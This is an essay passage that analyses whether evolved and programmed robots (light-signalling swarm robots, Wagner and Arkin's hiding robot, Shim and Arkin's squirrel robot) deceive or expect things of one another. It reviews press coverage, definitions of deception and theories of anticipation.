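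Part of the loss could also come from mutations that made some robots score badly without any other robot misleading them. In a colony with disabled lamps, the blue inputs are always zero, so mutations in the 12 connections from those inputs have no effect. Once the lamps work, the same mutations can make a robot circle after every light or flee from the crowd at the food.

Misleading and concealing are also hard to separate completely when a robot has only one lamp. When a robot turns off its lamp at the food, a larger share of the remaining lights is at empty places. If enough robots do this, a light becomes a poor sign of food even if no robot lights up more often at empty places. Robots that still approach single lamps then waste more time because others have concealed the food.

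### Lying robots in the press

Most journalists chose stronger words than the researchers. Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* covered the 2009 experiment, and Strickland's (2009) *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive* called the robots "greedy deception-bots". Both headlines are wrong about learning, since a robot's weights stay fixed throughout its life. "Lie" is also a poor description, because a lie normally requires a message with an accepted meaning, and the blue light never had one.

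*Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) gives a mostly accurate account under a similar headline. It describes robots that became "more secretive" and explains why the light never became completely useless. Apart from the headline and a few phrases, the article is about concealment.

Other reports misdescribed the experiment. Popular Science (2009) reported that the researchers had programmed the first robots to light up at the food, which makes later robots staying dark look like a betrayal, but the first robots had random weights. It also reported that a third of the robots evolved to "look for the liars" by avoiding the light. About a third did tend to avoid blue light, but they couldn't distinguish a misleading lamp from a helpful one. The researchers attribute the variety of responses to weak selection, which doesn't require the robots to detect lies.

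MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) misdescribes the experiment. It reports that related robots signal honestly within their "clan" and flash far from the food when outsiders arrive, but no outsiders arrived in any of the four treatments. Helpful and misleading signals evolved in separate populations, and no robot could have treated relatives and strangers differently, because its inputs didn't distinguish them. The behavior the article describes would be much better evidence of a partner model than the real result, because the robot would have to adjust its signal to its audience.

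According to Abrams, in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, "cheater" robots lit up to tell others that the poison was food, then fed in darkness themselves. The 2007 paper makes the weaker claim that robots lit up far from the food. The lamp is on the robot's body, so a robot can advertise the poison only by going near it, and it loses points if it drives onto the paper marking the poison.

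Zimmer (2007), in *Evolving Robotspeak*, is more careful, presenting the history of the misleading light as the scientists' speculation and remarking that there was "no code of honor in their silicon heads" when related robots cooperated. But Zimmer also writes that the deceptive robots ended up "performing disastrously", which is strong wording for a 4.7% loss.

One of the best criticisms came from a reader's comment under Slashdot's *Neural Networks-Equipped Robots Evolve the Ability To Deceive*: "This is concealing not deceiving." The reader suggested that to deceive, the robots would have to light up near the poison and draw others there while they looked for food. This test is a little too strict, since a light at any empty place can waste a rival's time. But the researchers were adopting the same distinction between concealing and deceiving, and most of the headlines missed it.

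### Applying the definitions

Because both papers concern the same treatment, it is more useful to apply the definitions to the behavior that each one emphasizes:

| Definition | Light at an empty place (2007) | Dark lamp at the food (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional: intentionally causing a false belief | No | No |
| Sobel's formula, with measured responses in place of beliefs | Yes | Yes, because it also covers withholding |
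| Skyrms: misinformation that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense | Yes, if the sender gains and its followers lose | Only if darkness counts as a signal |
| Fallis and Lewis: a misleading signal that persists because it benefits the sender | Yes, if that is why it persists | Only if darkness counts as a signal |
| McWhirter: harmful misuse of a signal, compared with the average sender | Yes, for robots whose lights mark food less often than average | Only if darkness counts as a signal |
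| Birch: exploiting a response that is useful in other situations | Yes, if selection favored it for this reason | No |
| Artiga and Paternotte (2018): the function of causing a misinformative state | Yes, if it spread by misinforming rivals | Doubtful, since rivals mostly stay uninformed |
| Artiga and Paternotte (2024): the function of causing a false representation by copying something | Yes, if it has this function and followers represent food | No, unless darkness represents "no food here" |
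| Mitri: a signal that evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than no signal | Yes, if it evolved for this reason | No |

Whether darkness counts as a signal matters for three of the definitions. A dark robot at the food emits no blue light, so from a distance it looks much like an empty patch of floor. Since nearly all of the arena is dark and has no food, darkness at any one spot hardly changes the probability of food there. Even if darkness is called a signal, it misinforms rivals only very slightly, so "concealment" is the better word for it.

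Unlike the other definitions, Mitri's compares how well robots do when they see the lights against a baseline. If they do worse than robots that see no lights, the lights may be deceptive. If they only do worse than they would with lamps that flash at random, Mitri calls the lights unreliable. Researchers can measure these differences by disabling the lamps or making them flash at random, which gives the comparison an advantage over asking whether a light is false. But the definition also requires that the signal evolved because it harms receivers, and researchers can't establish that from lower scores alone.

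Under most of the definitions, producing light at an empty place is deception, but usually only if the behavior evolved because it misled other robots. If it is only left over from random flashing, it still sends some robots to the wrong place, but it is more like the faulty robot's short circuit than the firefly's flash. Defenders of the functional view therefore have a reason to want the comparison with blind rivals.

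The experiments show that misleading lights can evolve in robots that have no model of their partners. The researchers rewarded robots only for time at the food, and the robots had no inputs or memory that could describe a rival. Even so, they evolved lamps that were more likely to be on away from the food than at it, and they tended to approach those lamps. This conclusion holds whichever explanation of the light at empty places is correct, and whether or not the followers expect to find anything there.

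Someone who argues that these robots can't deceive because they lack models of other agents can accept all of this. Even if the comparison with blind rivals showed that selection strongly favored the false light, they could still call it a misleading signal that no one intended.

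## Robots built to mislead, with and without a model of the target

Engineers have also built robots that are meant to mislead, unlike the evolved lights. Two come from Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Alan Wagner and Arkin programmed a robot that hides from a seeker and uses a model of the seeker to choose a false trail. Shim and Arkin (2012), in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, programmed a robot that has no model of the thief but guards its food stores by visiting empty ones when a thief is near.

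Both teams call their robots deceptive, and both use a definition from Bond and Robinson (1988), in *The evolution of deception*: "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator." Wagner and Arkin chose it because it includes unconscious and unintentional deception, such as a grasshopper's camouflage. It therefore covers deceivers that have no model of their target, although Wagner and Arkin's own robot has one. Unlike functional accounts, the definition doesn't require the benefit to explain why the communication occurs, so it might also cover a robot that feeds better because a short circuit makes it signal falsely.

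### The hiding robot

In Wagner and Arkin's example, attackers overrun a military base, and a valuable robot has to hide in one of three corridors. The seeker can search only one. The robot represents this as an outcome matrix, a table of what each side gets for each combination of actions. Such tables come from game theory and from interdependence theory, a psychological theory of how people's rewards depend on what others do. Suppose that the robot has picked the left corridor:

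| Seeker searches | Robot gets | Seeker gets | What the robot wants the seeker to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Center | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Right | 10 | −10 | 10 |

The robot deceives only if its own payoff depends heavily on what the seeker does, since otherwise it has little to gain from influencing the seeker. Their interests must also conflict, or a true signal would serve the robot just as well. The program calculates a score for each condition, and requires dependence to be above a threshold and correspondence (how far the two sides' payoffs rise and fall together) to be below −0.33. A purely competitive game scores 0.5 for dependence and −1 for correspondence. With a dependence threshold of 0.66, the robot wouldn't deceive even in that game, so a corrected version of Wagner and Arkin's paper lowers the threshold to 0.49.

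In a simulation with 1,000 random matrices, 19.1% met both conditions, and an agent that deceived in those cases received significantly higher payoffs than one that never did. The simulation made the target act on false payoffs, either always or 80% of the time, so it shows that successful deception raises an agent's payoff but doesn't show how an agent could mislead its target.

For that, the robot needs its partner model, which lists what the seeker can do and what each outcome is worth to the seeker. A small network of probabilities also links the robot's location to three kinds of evidence: heat, sound and tracks. The robot then chooses a false trail as follows:

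1. It finds the seeker's action that would be worst for the robot, which here is searching the left corridor.
2. It lowers the seeker's payoff for that action and raises the payoffs for the others. The result is the "induced matrix", the view of the situation that the robot wants the seeker to have. In the experiments each change was 20 points, which gives the last column of the table.
3. For each false signal it could produce, it uses the partner model to predict how the signal would change the seeker's view.
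4. It picks a signal whose predicted effect comes close to the induced matrix.
5. It produces the signal and hides in the left corridor.

In one of Wagner and Arkin's calculations for the third step, the heat, sound and tracks all point to the right-hand corridor. The network then gives a probability of 0.93 that the robot is on the right and 0.03 for each of the other corridors. The seeker's payoff for finding the robot is 10, so its expected payoff is 9.3 for going right and 0.3 for going left. The robot therefore predicts that the seeker will go right.

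Arkin, in *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012), calls partner modeling "a simplistic view of theory of mind". The robot certainly predicts what the seeker will do. It is less clear whether it also represents what the seeker believes, because Wagner and Arkin describe the network's main variable both as the robot's location and as the corridor the seeker will search. But the induced matrix is a stored description of a false view, and the robot selects its signal to produce that view in the seeker. This comes close to what the traditional definition of deception requires, and the light-emitting robots have nothing like it.

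### What the partner model added

Wagner and Arkin tested whether a hider deceives better when it knows more about the seeker. They simulated eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision sensors, including a type with no sensors. The hider could use a heat source, a sound or a set of tracks as a false signal. Before hiding, it asked the seeker up to three questions, such as whether the seeker had an infrared sensor, and the seeker answered honestly.

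The seeker went to the wrong corridor in 78% of runs when the hider asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions. A seeker that searches at random goes wrong two thirds of the time, and seekers without sensors went wrong about as often. Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions, but neither percentage is possible with 30 runs. Their margins of error, 3 to 5 percentage points, would fit about 240 runs, or 30 for each type of seeker.

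Some simple arithmetic gives similar results. Suppose that the hider leaves one signal at a time, and that any seeker able to detect it falls for it. If the hider picks the signal at random, the seeker can detect it half the time, so the hider succeeds in

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 83%

of runs. If the hider knows which sensors the seeker has, it has to rely on luck only against the one seeker in eight that has none, so it succeeds in

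7/8 + 1/8 × 2/3 ≈ 96%.

The partner model therefore seems to have helped mainly by stopping the hider from leaving tracks for a seeker that couldn't see them.

On the same assumptions, a hider with no model of the seeker could also reach 96% by always leaving all three signals in the same wrong corridor. Knowing which sensors the seeker has helps if leaving signals takes a lot of effort or there is time for only one, but the experiment doesn't show that deception requires this knowledge.

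Wagner and Arkin make the stronger claim that a robot must have specific knowledge of its target to deceive it effectively, but they add that this knowledge "need not be explicit". They credit camouflaged animals with implicit knowledge of what predators can perceive, since coloring works only against predators that see color. In that sense, the light-emitting robots have implicit knowledge that their rivals approach blue light. Allowing implicit knowledge makes the claim easier to accept, but the claim then no longer implies that deceivers need a partner model. Wagner and Arkin themselves cite the experiment by Floreano and colleagues as evidence that deception can occur with little or no planning.

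They also tested their method on real robots. On its way to each of three hiding places, the hider drove past colored markers and usually knocked some over. It made ten trips to each place to learn which fallen markers went with which place. To deceive the seeker, it set off toward one place, knocked over the markers associated with that place, and then turned toward another. The seeker, which had made its own ten trips to each place, searched the wrong one in 15 of 20 trials.

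That total is weak evidence, because a seeker choosing at random would go wrong in 15 or more trials about 30% of the time. The results are more convincing when separated by signal. The hider produced the wrong signal in seven trials, for example by missing the marker it was supposed to hit, and all five failures to mislead the seeker occurred in those trials. In the 13 trials with the right signal, the seeker went to the wrong place every time, which would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

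The hider predicted how the seeker would interpret the markers using data from its own trips, not from watching the seeker. If the three places are equally likely beforehand and only the red marker has fallen, the hider's data give the center place a probability of 0.85, and the seeker's data give it 0.94. The hider's model was therefore somewhat inaccurate, but it still predicted the seeker's choice correctly because the center was the most likely place in both sets of data.

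### The squirrel robot

Shim and Arkin based their robot on a report that tree squirrels visit empty storage sites when a potential thief is nearby. (Whether real squirrels have any idea what the thief is thinking is a separate question.) The controller moves between three main states:

| State | What the robot does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | Collects food and takes it to its storage places | One place has enough food |
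| True patrol | Visits the full stores and waits one second for each item there | The robot detects a competitor |
| False patrol | Visits empty places and waits at each | The competitor is out of sight |

During a true patrol, the robot prefers stores with more food. The probability that it goes from store i to store j is

P(i → j) = nⱼ / (total number of items in all stores except i),

where nⱼ is the number of items in store j. If three stores contain 10, 1 and 1 items, a robot at the second store goes to the first with probability 10/11, or about 0.91. During a false patrol, it is equally likely to go to any of the other empty places.

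The competitor robot wanders until it detects the squirrel robot, then measures how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. If it stays longer than a set threshold, the competitor goes there to steal food. This rule works while the squirrel robot is visiting full stores, but it fails when the squirrel robot waits at empty places.

In 30 simulated runs with the false patrol, the competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to find a real store and start stealing, compared with 7.69 minutes in 30 runs without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). Shim and Arkin, in *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), added tests with real robots, using two full stores and three empty places. They ran five trials for each time limit from one to ten minutes. Without the false patrol, the competitor found a full store in all five trials when it had at least three minutes.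 With the false patrol, it needed at least five minutes to do the same, so the trick delays theft but doesn't prevent it.

The squirrel robot has no model of its competitor. Its controller doesn't represent what the competitor believes, where it has been, what it has seen or where it is likely to search. In Shim and Arkin's list of states and triggers, the squirrel robot's only information about the competitor is whether its own camera detects a patch of the right color. The competitor carried an orange ball for the camera to detect, and an orange ball lying on the floor would presumably start the false patrol too. The squirrel robot does keep track of its current state and how much food is in each store, so it is less purely reactive than Braitenberg's Vehicle 2a.

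Even so, the squirrel robot changes its behavior when it has an audience, which the light-emitting robots can't do. It needs only a color detector to do this, so such a change doesn't by itself show that an agent is thinking about its audience.

The people who understood how the competitor would react were Shim and Arkin, who programmed both robots. They knew that it would treat a long stop as a sign of food. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels*, the trick works because all the thief knows is that squirrel robots like to visit their stores. (Despite the headline, the squirrel robot doesn't learn the behavior.)

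*A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (Shim, 2013) classifies deceptive robots by whether they deceive humans or something else, whether the deception benefits the robot or the victim, and whether it works through physical disguise or behavior (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). This gives eight types. Shim and Arkin put the evolved robots, the hiding robot and the squirrel robot in the same type, because all of them deceive nonhumans through behavior for their own benefit. Shim and Arkin describe behavioral deception as working partly through a robot's mental representations, but only the hiding robot represents its target. The taxonomy therefore doesn't separate robots that model their target from robots that don't, which is the difference that matters most here.

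### When the target changes its habits

This difference matters when the target changes. If the competitor stops raiding places where the squirrel robot waits in plain view, the squirrel robot will still visit empty places whenever it detects orange, but will gain nothing by doing so. A competitor that noticed the pattern could use these visits to rule out places to search. Someone would have to write a new rule to make the deception work again.

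The hiding robot can adapt to some changes without being reprogrammed. If a seeker replaces its camera with a microphone, the hider can find out by asking, update its information about the seeker, and then make a noise instead of leaving tracks.

But the hider wouldn't notice if seekers learned to distrust tracks. Wagner and Arkin prevented both robots from learning from earlier rounds to keep the experiment from becoming a competition between learning algorithms. If a seeker always avoided the corridor with tracks, the hider would still leave false ones. The seeker would then choose between the two remaining corridors and find the hider half the time, compared with a third of the time if there were no tracks.

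Correcting the probabilities in the partner model would be enough to fix this. If the model predicted that the seeker would avoid tracks, the same search through possible signals would favor tracks leading to the robot's real hiding place, provided the robot had that option. This double bluff wouldn't be deception by Bond and Robinson's definition, because the trail is true.

In a longer contest, the hider would also need to represent what the seeker had concluded about its tricks, what the seeker thought the hider expected, and so on. Arkin acknowledges that deception over longer periods requires far more sophisticated models of the target. The hiding robot adapts better than the squirrel robot, but only to changes that its model can describe and the robot can find out about.

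### Plans worked out in advance

The table of reactions that Billing described lets a robot make the same choices as a planner without the planner's model. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, called such a set of stored reactions a "universal plan". The environment determines which part of the plan the robot carries out. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes a universal plan as a function from states to operators, so it gives the robot an action for its current situation instead of a sequence of steps to a goal.

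A programmer could replace the simulated hider's planner with a table. For each of the seeker's three possible sensors, the hider knows that the seeker has it, knows that the seeker lacks it, or hasn't asked. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states of knowledge, and with three hiding places there are 81 situations. The programmer could run the planner once for each situation and store its choice in the table. For example, if the robot is on the left and knows the seeker can only hear, the stored choice might be to make a noise on the right. As long as the planner breaks ties in a fixed way, the new hider will leave the same trails as the original and fool seekers just as often, but it will no longer predict what any seeker will do.

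The programmer and the planner still have the model, but the robot now has only a table of the model's results. Someone who studied the table could work out that it relies on seekers approaching noises, but no part of the robot represents that fact separately. If seekers began to avoid noises, the programmer could change a few probabilities in the original hider and let it recalculate its choices. In the new hider, the programmer would have to replace every row that relied on noise.

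This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of situations grows. With 30 yes-or-no facts about the seeker instead of three, the table would need more than three billion rows, even if the hider always knew every answer. Shorter descriptions are sometimes possible, but Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved a general limit in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*. If a universal plan's size and running time grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, the plan can't satisfy even a weak standard of completeness (roughly, reaching the goal whenever possible) unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. So an agent that keeps finding good tricks against many unfamiliar opponents is probably working some of them out as it goes, but success in a game with 81 situations is not evidence of this.

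The table creates a problem for the argument from missing models. The new hider has no model of any other agent, so according to the argument it doesn't deceive, although it leaves exactly the same false trails as a robot that chooses them to mislead. A defender could reply that the real deceiver is the programmer who used the model to make the table. The same reply applies to the squirrel robot, whose designers knew how the competitor would respond.

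But suppose the hider calculates all 81 rows itself overnight, deletes its partner model to save memory, and uses the table the next day. It would leave all the same trails, so it would be strange if deleting a file stopped it from being a deceiver. As with the shop assistant's rigid habit, defenders who want to call it a deceiver have to rely on its history.

They could still deny that the evolved robots deceive, since no planner worked out those robots' thirty weights. But the hider with the table also runs without a model of its partner, so they would have to argue that planning can make a rule deceptive and selection can't.

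The functional account counts both versions of the hider as deceptive because their false trails have the function of misleading seekers, whether the robot calculates the trails or looks them up in a table. The squirrel robot's visits to empty places have the same function. The two hiders deceive equally well until seekers stop trusting noises. After that, only the original can use a corrected description of the seeker to find a better signal.

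## Whether a reactive agent can expect anything of others

A hider that looks up its false trails in a table can count as a deceiver because of how the table came about. The claim that a reactive agent expects something is harder to defend. If you expect a friend at eight and she hasn't arrived by half past, you notice, and you phone her or start eating. Most accounts treat an expectation as a state of this kind, which the agent itself has and which events can disappoint. A history of selection can explain why a robot drives toward lights, but it doesn't give the robot such a state.

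Defenders of the functional view must therefore either find a state inside the robot that could count as an expectation or argue that an expectation, like a history of selection, can lie outside the robot.

### Castelfranchi's ladder

In *Mind as an Anticipatory Device*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2005) analyzes an expectation as a belief combined with goals. The agent believes that something will happen, has the goal of finding out whether it does, and has another goal that the event would help or hinder. Someone waiting for a bus believes that it will come at ten past, looks down the road to check, and wants to get to work. Someone who didn't check would have only a belief about the timetable, and someone who checked but had no wish to get to work would have only a prediction.

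Agents can be ready for an event in simpler ways. Castelfranchi uses "pseudo-expectation" for behavior that suits a coming event only because something that usually precedes the event triggers it. For example, a robot might slow down on dark floor in an arena where the floor is dark near the walls. It responds only to the floor, and would slow down in the same place if the wall were removed, but it seems cautious about walls because it is always moving slowly when it reaches one.

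The next step up is a rule that also stores its expected result, such as "if there is blue light ahead and I drive toward it, I will reach food within ten seconds." After ten seconds, the robot compares this prediction with its food sensor's reading and strengthens or weakens the rule. University of Tübingen's *Cognitive Modeling* describes existing programs of this kind, called anticipatory learning classifier systems, in which each rule has a condition, an action and an anticipated effect. Suppose the rule about blue light has a strength of 0.6, each failure reduces its strength by a fifth, and the robot ignores rules with a strength below 0.4. After one light without food the strength is 0.48, and after two it is 0.384, so the robot stops driving toward blue lights.

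A full expectation adds goals to a prediction. The robot might be low on energy, predict food at the light, keep checking its floor sensor to find out whether the food is there, and have a more distant food source in mind in case the prediction fails.

### Do weather computers expect rain?

In Castelfranchi's view, computers that forecast the weather make predictions but don't have expectations. Rain makes no difference to them.

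This is less clear than it sounds, because forecasting programs compare new measurements with the last forecast and start the next one from a mixture of the two. If the forecast was 12 degrees, the measurement is 10, and both get equal weight, the next forecast starts from 11. A standard method for this is the Kalman filter, which *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) gives as a classic example of prediction from a model. A weather computer of this kind stores a prediction, checks it, and does something different if it was wrong. If having the goal of finding out just means having a standing procedure for checking, the computer has that goal too.

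It still has no stake in the rain. If someone connected it to a garden sprinkler and programmed it to keep the soil moist, rain would affect a goal, at least in the sense in which a thermostat has one. Yet it would be odd if adding a sprinkler turned a prediction into an expectation. Castelfranchi could reply that the goal is really the gardener's. But people also seem to expect things they don't care about, for instance that the next song on the radio will be slow. Having a stake may therefore matter more to hoping or worrying than to expecting. Reactive agents don't meet even the weaker requirement of making a prediction and checking it, so the judgment about them doesn't depend on whether expecting requires a stake.

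### Anticipation in a well-designed program

Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, use "anticipation" more broadly. They call a system implicitly anticipatory if it has no knowledge of future consequences but evolution or a designer has given it reactive rules that suit what usually happens next. Explicitly anticipatory systems represent the future in some way, and the researchers divide them by what they use the representation for. The examples here are invented:

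| Type of anticipation | What the agent has | Example in the robots' arena |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Rules that suit the usual course of events | Driving toward blue light because this led earlier robots to food |
| Payoff | An estimate of the reward from each action | A stored value of 0.6 for following lights and 0.3 for wandering |
| Sensory | A prediction that helps it process its input | Predicting that a lamp will look bigger as the robot approaches, and attending to it if it doesn't |
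| State | A prediction of a future situation that helps it choose an action | Predicting that the food will be crowded on arrival, and going elsewhere |

An agent that anticipates payoffs predicts how well an action will turn out, but not what will happen. A robot that expects a payoff of 0.6 from a light and gets 0 can lower its estimate, so it has a prediction that events can contradict. Not every robot that learns from reward has such a prediction. The trained robot in the earlier example changes because food arrived, not because the amount differed from a prediction, so its learning rule needs no stored estimate.

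Butz and colleagues also discuss social anticipation, arguing that an agent must recognize individuals and predict their behavior and goals to avoid betrayal while still benefiting from cooperation. The light-following robots can't tell one rival from another, so they can't anticipate in this way. Their implicit anticipation is close to what Castelfranchi calls pseudo-expectation, though his term suggests that the robots only appear to anticipate, rather than doing so in a modest way.

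### Anticipation without a model

Some researchers think this approach overrates internal predictions. Stepp and Turvey adopt Daniel Dubois's distinction between weak anticipation, which comes from a model of the thing anticipated, and strong anticipation, which comes from the way a system is coupled to that thing. They define anticipating as staying ahead of something else in time, whether or not anyone has predicted it.

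One example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. The player could estimate the ball's speed and angle and calculate where it will land, or could run so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed. A player who manages the second will be in the right place when the ball comes down, without having predicted where that would be.

Their main example is anticipating synchronization, which physicists have demonstrated with a pair of lasers. The transmitter's light reaches the receiver almost immediately but returns to the transmitter only after a delay, and it affects what each laser does next. If the delay is two seconds (in reality it is far shorter), a fluctuation that leaves the transmitter at second 10 affects the receiver at second 10 and the transmitter itself at second 12. Both lasers respond to it in the same way, so the receiver is always two seconds ahead. It is ahead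 only because it gets the same input earlier, though this looks like remarkable foresight because the transmitter's light fluctuates chaotically.

In another version, the delay is in the receiver. If x is the state of the transmitter and y the state of the receiver, they change at the rates

x′ = f(x)

y′ = f(y) + k(x − y_τ),

where f is the law that both follow when left alone, k is the strength of the coupling, and y_τ is the receiver's state a time τ ago. The last term pushes the receiver to make its past state match the transmitter's present state. If it succeeds, the receiver's present state matches the transmitter's state a time τ from now.

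Suppose the transmitter and receiver would both normally rise by 1 unit per second, with τ = 2 seconds and k = 0.2. At second 20 the transmitter is at 20 and the receiver is at 22. The receiver was at 20 two seconds ago, so the last term is zero and both continue to rise. If someone now knocks the transmitter back to 15, the last term becomes 0.2 × (15 − 20) = −1, which cancels the receiver's normal rise. The receiver stays at 22 for two seconds, and then its lead gradually shrinks back to 2 units. In a similar simulation by Stepp and Turvey, the transmitter suddenly changes course, which "fools" the receiver. They see this as an analogue of an incorrect prediction and of surprise.

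It is debatable whether this is anticipation without a model. In the equations above, the receiver follows the same law as the transmitter, so a critic could call the receiver a model of the transmitter. Stepp and Turvey answer that the laws can differ, and in one of their simulations a simple oscillator runs ahead of a chaotic system. But they found that anticipation becomes less reliable when the two systems have different parameters, which suggests that it depends partly on the systems' similarity.

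The term k(x − y_τ) compares the receiver's earlier state with the signal arriving now, and the difference changes what the receiver does. This is close to Castelfranchi's rule with a stored result. The light-following robots have no such term. Stepp and Turvey say that strong anticipation requires the right organization, and even reversing the sign of the coupling term destroys it. They also attribute the anticipation to the two coupled systems together. So even if they are right, it doesn't follow that every reactive agent anticipates, or that the anticipation belongs to the agent.

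Riegler's *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition* applies the idea of strong anticipation to animals. If an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose rolls it back with her bill. If you take the egg away halfway, she continues the movement until her bill reaches the nest. Riegler holds that the behavior anticipates the egg's return because it follows a fixed course that has usually led to that result, although the goose has no explicit expectation of it. The anticipation can therefore fail without the goose noticing.

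Riegler makes a good point that behavior can suit the future without a model, but also argues that an internal model of the outside world can't exist. Riegler's reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's countless consequences are relevant. This is a serious problem for a model of everything, but robots can run useful models of a few things in a small space.

Riegler's own proposal for artificial minds also includes some checking. It consists of schemata, sets of conditions with sequences of actions, and conditions within a sequence act as checkpoints that test whether the behavior is still on track. A goose with a checkpoint for the feel of the egg would stop when the egg disappeared. It would then be natural to say that she had expected to feel the egg, even if she had no picture of it back in the nest.

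### A robot that follows a light and finds nothing

A robot may drive toward another robot's blue light and find no food there. Its food input is 0 before it sees the light, on the way, and when it arrives. Its front blue input is high, so it keeps pushing toward the lamp, and it follows if the other robot drives off with the lamp on. Its thirty weights have not changed, so it will respond the same way to another light a minute later, and would still do so after a hundred lights without food.

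The robot registers the absence of food only in the sense that it would have stayed if there had been some. Its food input is also 0 when it has wandered into an empty corner without following anything, and the controller responds the same way in both places. To be disappointed, the robot would have to respond differently when there should have been food, and it has no state that could make this difference.

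Even if the robot's blue input falsely represents food at the lamp, that doesn't make it an expectation. The input would represent where food is now, and nothing in the robot could detect the error.

Whether an agent expects something depends on whether it could register the expectation's failure, not on whether it ever gets the chance. Someone who dies on the way to the station did expect the train, even if it never came, because they would have noticed its absence had they lived. The robot couldn't register a failure however long it waited at the lamp.

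### Could the lineage expect what the robot doesn't?

In the experiment by Mitri and colleagues, the robots' attraction to blue light increased until generation 36 and then fell until about generation 200. The light was most informative in generation 16, so the attraction kept growing for 20 generations after the light had begun to become less informative. One could say that the lineage learned to expect food at lights, was disappointed, and slowly revised its expectation. The response weakened after it stopped being useful, much like the rule that lost a fifth of its strength with each empty light.

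Biologists sometimes describe inherited behavior in similar terms. Riegler calls hibernation an inborn anticipation because animals prepare for winter even if they have never experienced one. The preparation suits conditions their ancestors faced many times.

But selection acts only on a robot's total score, so it doesn't compare a prediction with an outcome. A robot that followed three empty lights and a robot that sat on the poison for a while can end up with the same score, which doesn't show which of them a light misled. The rule with a stored result fails only when food doesn't follow a light, so its strength records how well lights predict food. The lineage's response to light records this much less directly, because many other things affect which robots reproduce.

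The lineage also has no next action. When its response to light weakens, no individual robot has changed its behavior. Robots with a strong response have left fewer copies, and others have replaced them. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) mentions Dennett's term "Darwinian creatures" for organisms that can adapt only in this way, and the light-following robots fit it. Dennett's "Skinnerian creatures" can also learn by trying things out, and his "Popperian creatures" can reject a bad action by testing it on an internal model. Saying that the robots' lineage expects food at lights is useful shorthand for a population that has adapted to its past. But an individual robot doesn't share every property of its lineage, such as being 500 generations old, and it doesn't expect food at lights just because the lineage does.

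### Light or other robots

Even if we credited the robot or its lineage with an expectation, it might not be about other robots. The light indicated food only because robots gathered around food with their lamps on, so explaining why the response evolved requires mentioning other robots. But an explanation of a state can mention things the state isn't about. For example, a sailor who steers by a lighthouse depends on its keeper but may be thinking only about the rocks.

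If the researchers had mounted blue lamps on posts around the food and bred robots without lamps, selection could have produced the same response to blue light. In an arena with light-emitting rivals, such a robot would treat them as it treated the posts. The most we could attribute to either population is something like "food where it's blue." An expectation about another robot would have to depend on something about that robot, such as where it was heading, and continue to do so after its lamp went out.

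The signaling robot has no expectations of its rivals either, since it would keep lighting up in the same places even if they all began to flee from blue light.

### Robots that predict other robots

Other robots do predict what those around them will do. Blum and colleagues built a robot that has to get down a narrow corridor in which five other robots are moving around at random. The others have only simple rules for avoiding obstacles, in the style of Braitenberg's vehicles. The smart robot has what the researchers call a consequence engine, a simulation of itself, the other robots and the corridor. About twice a second, the engine works as follows:

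1. A motion-capture system supplies the current positions and directions of all the robots.
2. The engine takes one of the robot's possible next actions, such as heading for a particular point on a grid of 18, and simulates what all the robots would do.
3. It marks the action as dangerous if another robot would come within 22 centimeters.
4. It repeats this for other actions, and the robot chooses the one that makes the best progress without danger.

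Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots* reports that the "danger ratio," a measure of how often other robots came too close, fell from about 20% with a purely reactive controller to zero with an internal model. The robot with the model traveled a little farther and took a little longer. The simulated robots ran the same program as the real ones, so the model was unusually accurate and the task was easier than walking through a crowd.

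These predictions are clearly about other agents, since they describe where a particular robot will go and change if it turns. They include nothing about the robot's thoughts, but a partner model doesn't need to include thoughts.

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a later experiment in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other from opposite directions. They passed each other smoothly in four of five runs. In the other run, each predicted that the other would keep going straight, and both turned toward the same side. They then sidestepped back and forth, as people sometimes do on sidewalks, before they got past each other.

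These two robots made false predictions about each other, but this does not show that they expected something and then reconsidered. Half a second later, each engine started a new simulation from the other robot's actual position. In the cycle that Blum and colleagues describe, no step compares the old prediction with what happened, and the models of the other robots are hard-coded. A robot that kept turning in an unusual way could therefore cause a false prediction every half second. The two robots recovered because they had new information about each other's positions, and they would have done the same without the earlier predictions.

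Winfield also describes a robot that can change its model of another. It moves to intercept a second robot, which stands in for a human, if it predicts that the second robot is heading into danger. In some experiments it first called out a warning. If the second robot replied that it had understood, the first robot changed its label from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and didn't intervene. From then on, the first robot treats that individual according to its new label, which the light-following robots can't do. But the change comes from a reply. If the "responsible" robot walked into danger anyway, the first robot wouldn't change the label back unless someone added a rule for this.

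An agent can also be very good at predicting the results of its own actions without expecting anything of other agents. *Anticipation as a Mechanism for Complex Behavior in Artificial Agents* (Mellmann, Schlotter and colleagues) describes soccer robots that simulate several possible kicks, predict where the ball would stop after each, and choose the best. They simulate each kick several times with slightly different values to allow for errors in what they see and how they kick. This worked better than a set of fixed rules. But the robots predicted where the ball would go, and the researchers were still working on simulating other players' decisions.

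### The disappointment test

These cases suggest testing whether an agent expects something by checking whether it stores a prediction whose failure changes what it does next. For an expectation about another agent, the prediction must also be about that agent's beliefs, goals or future actions.

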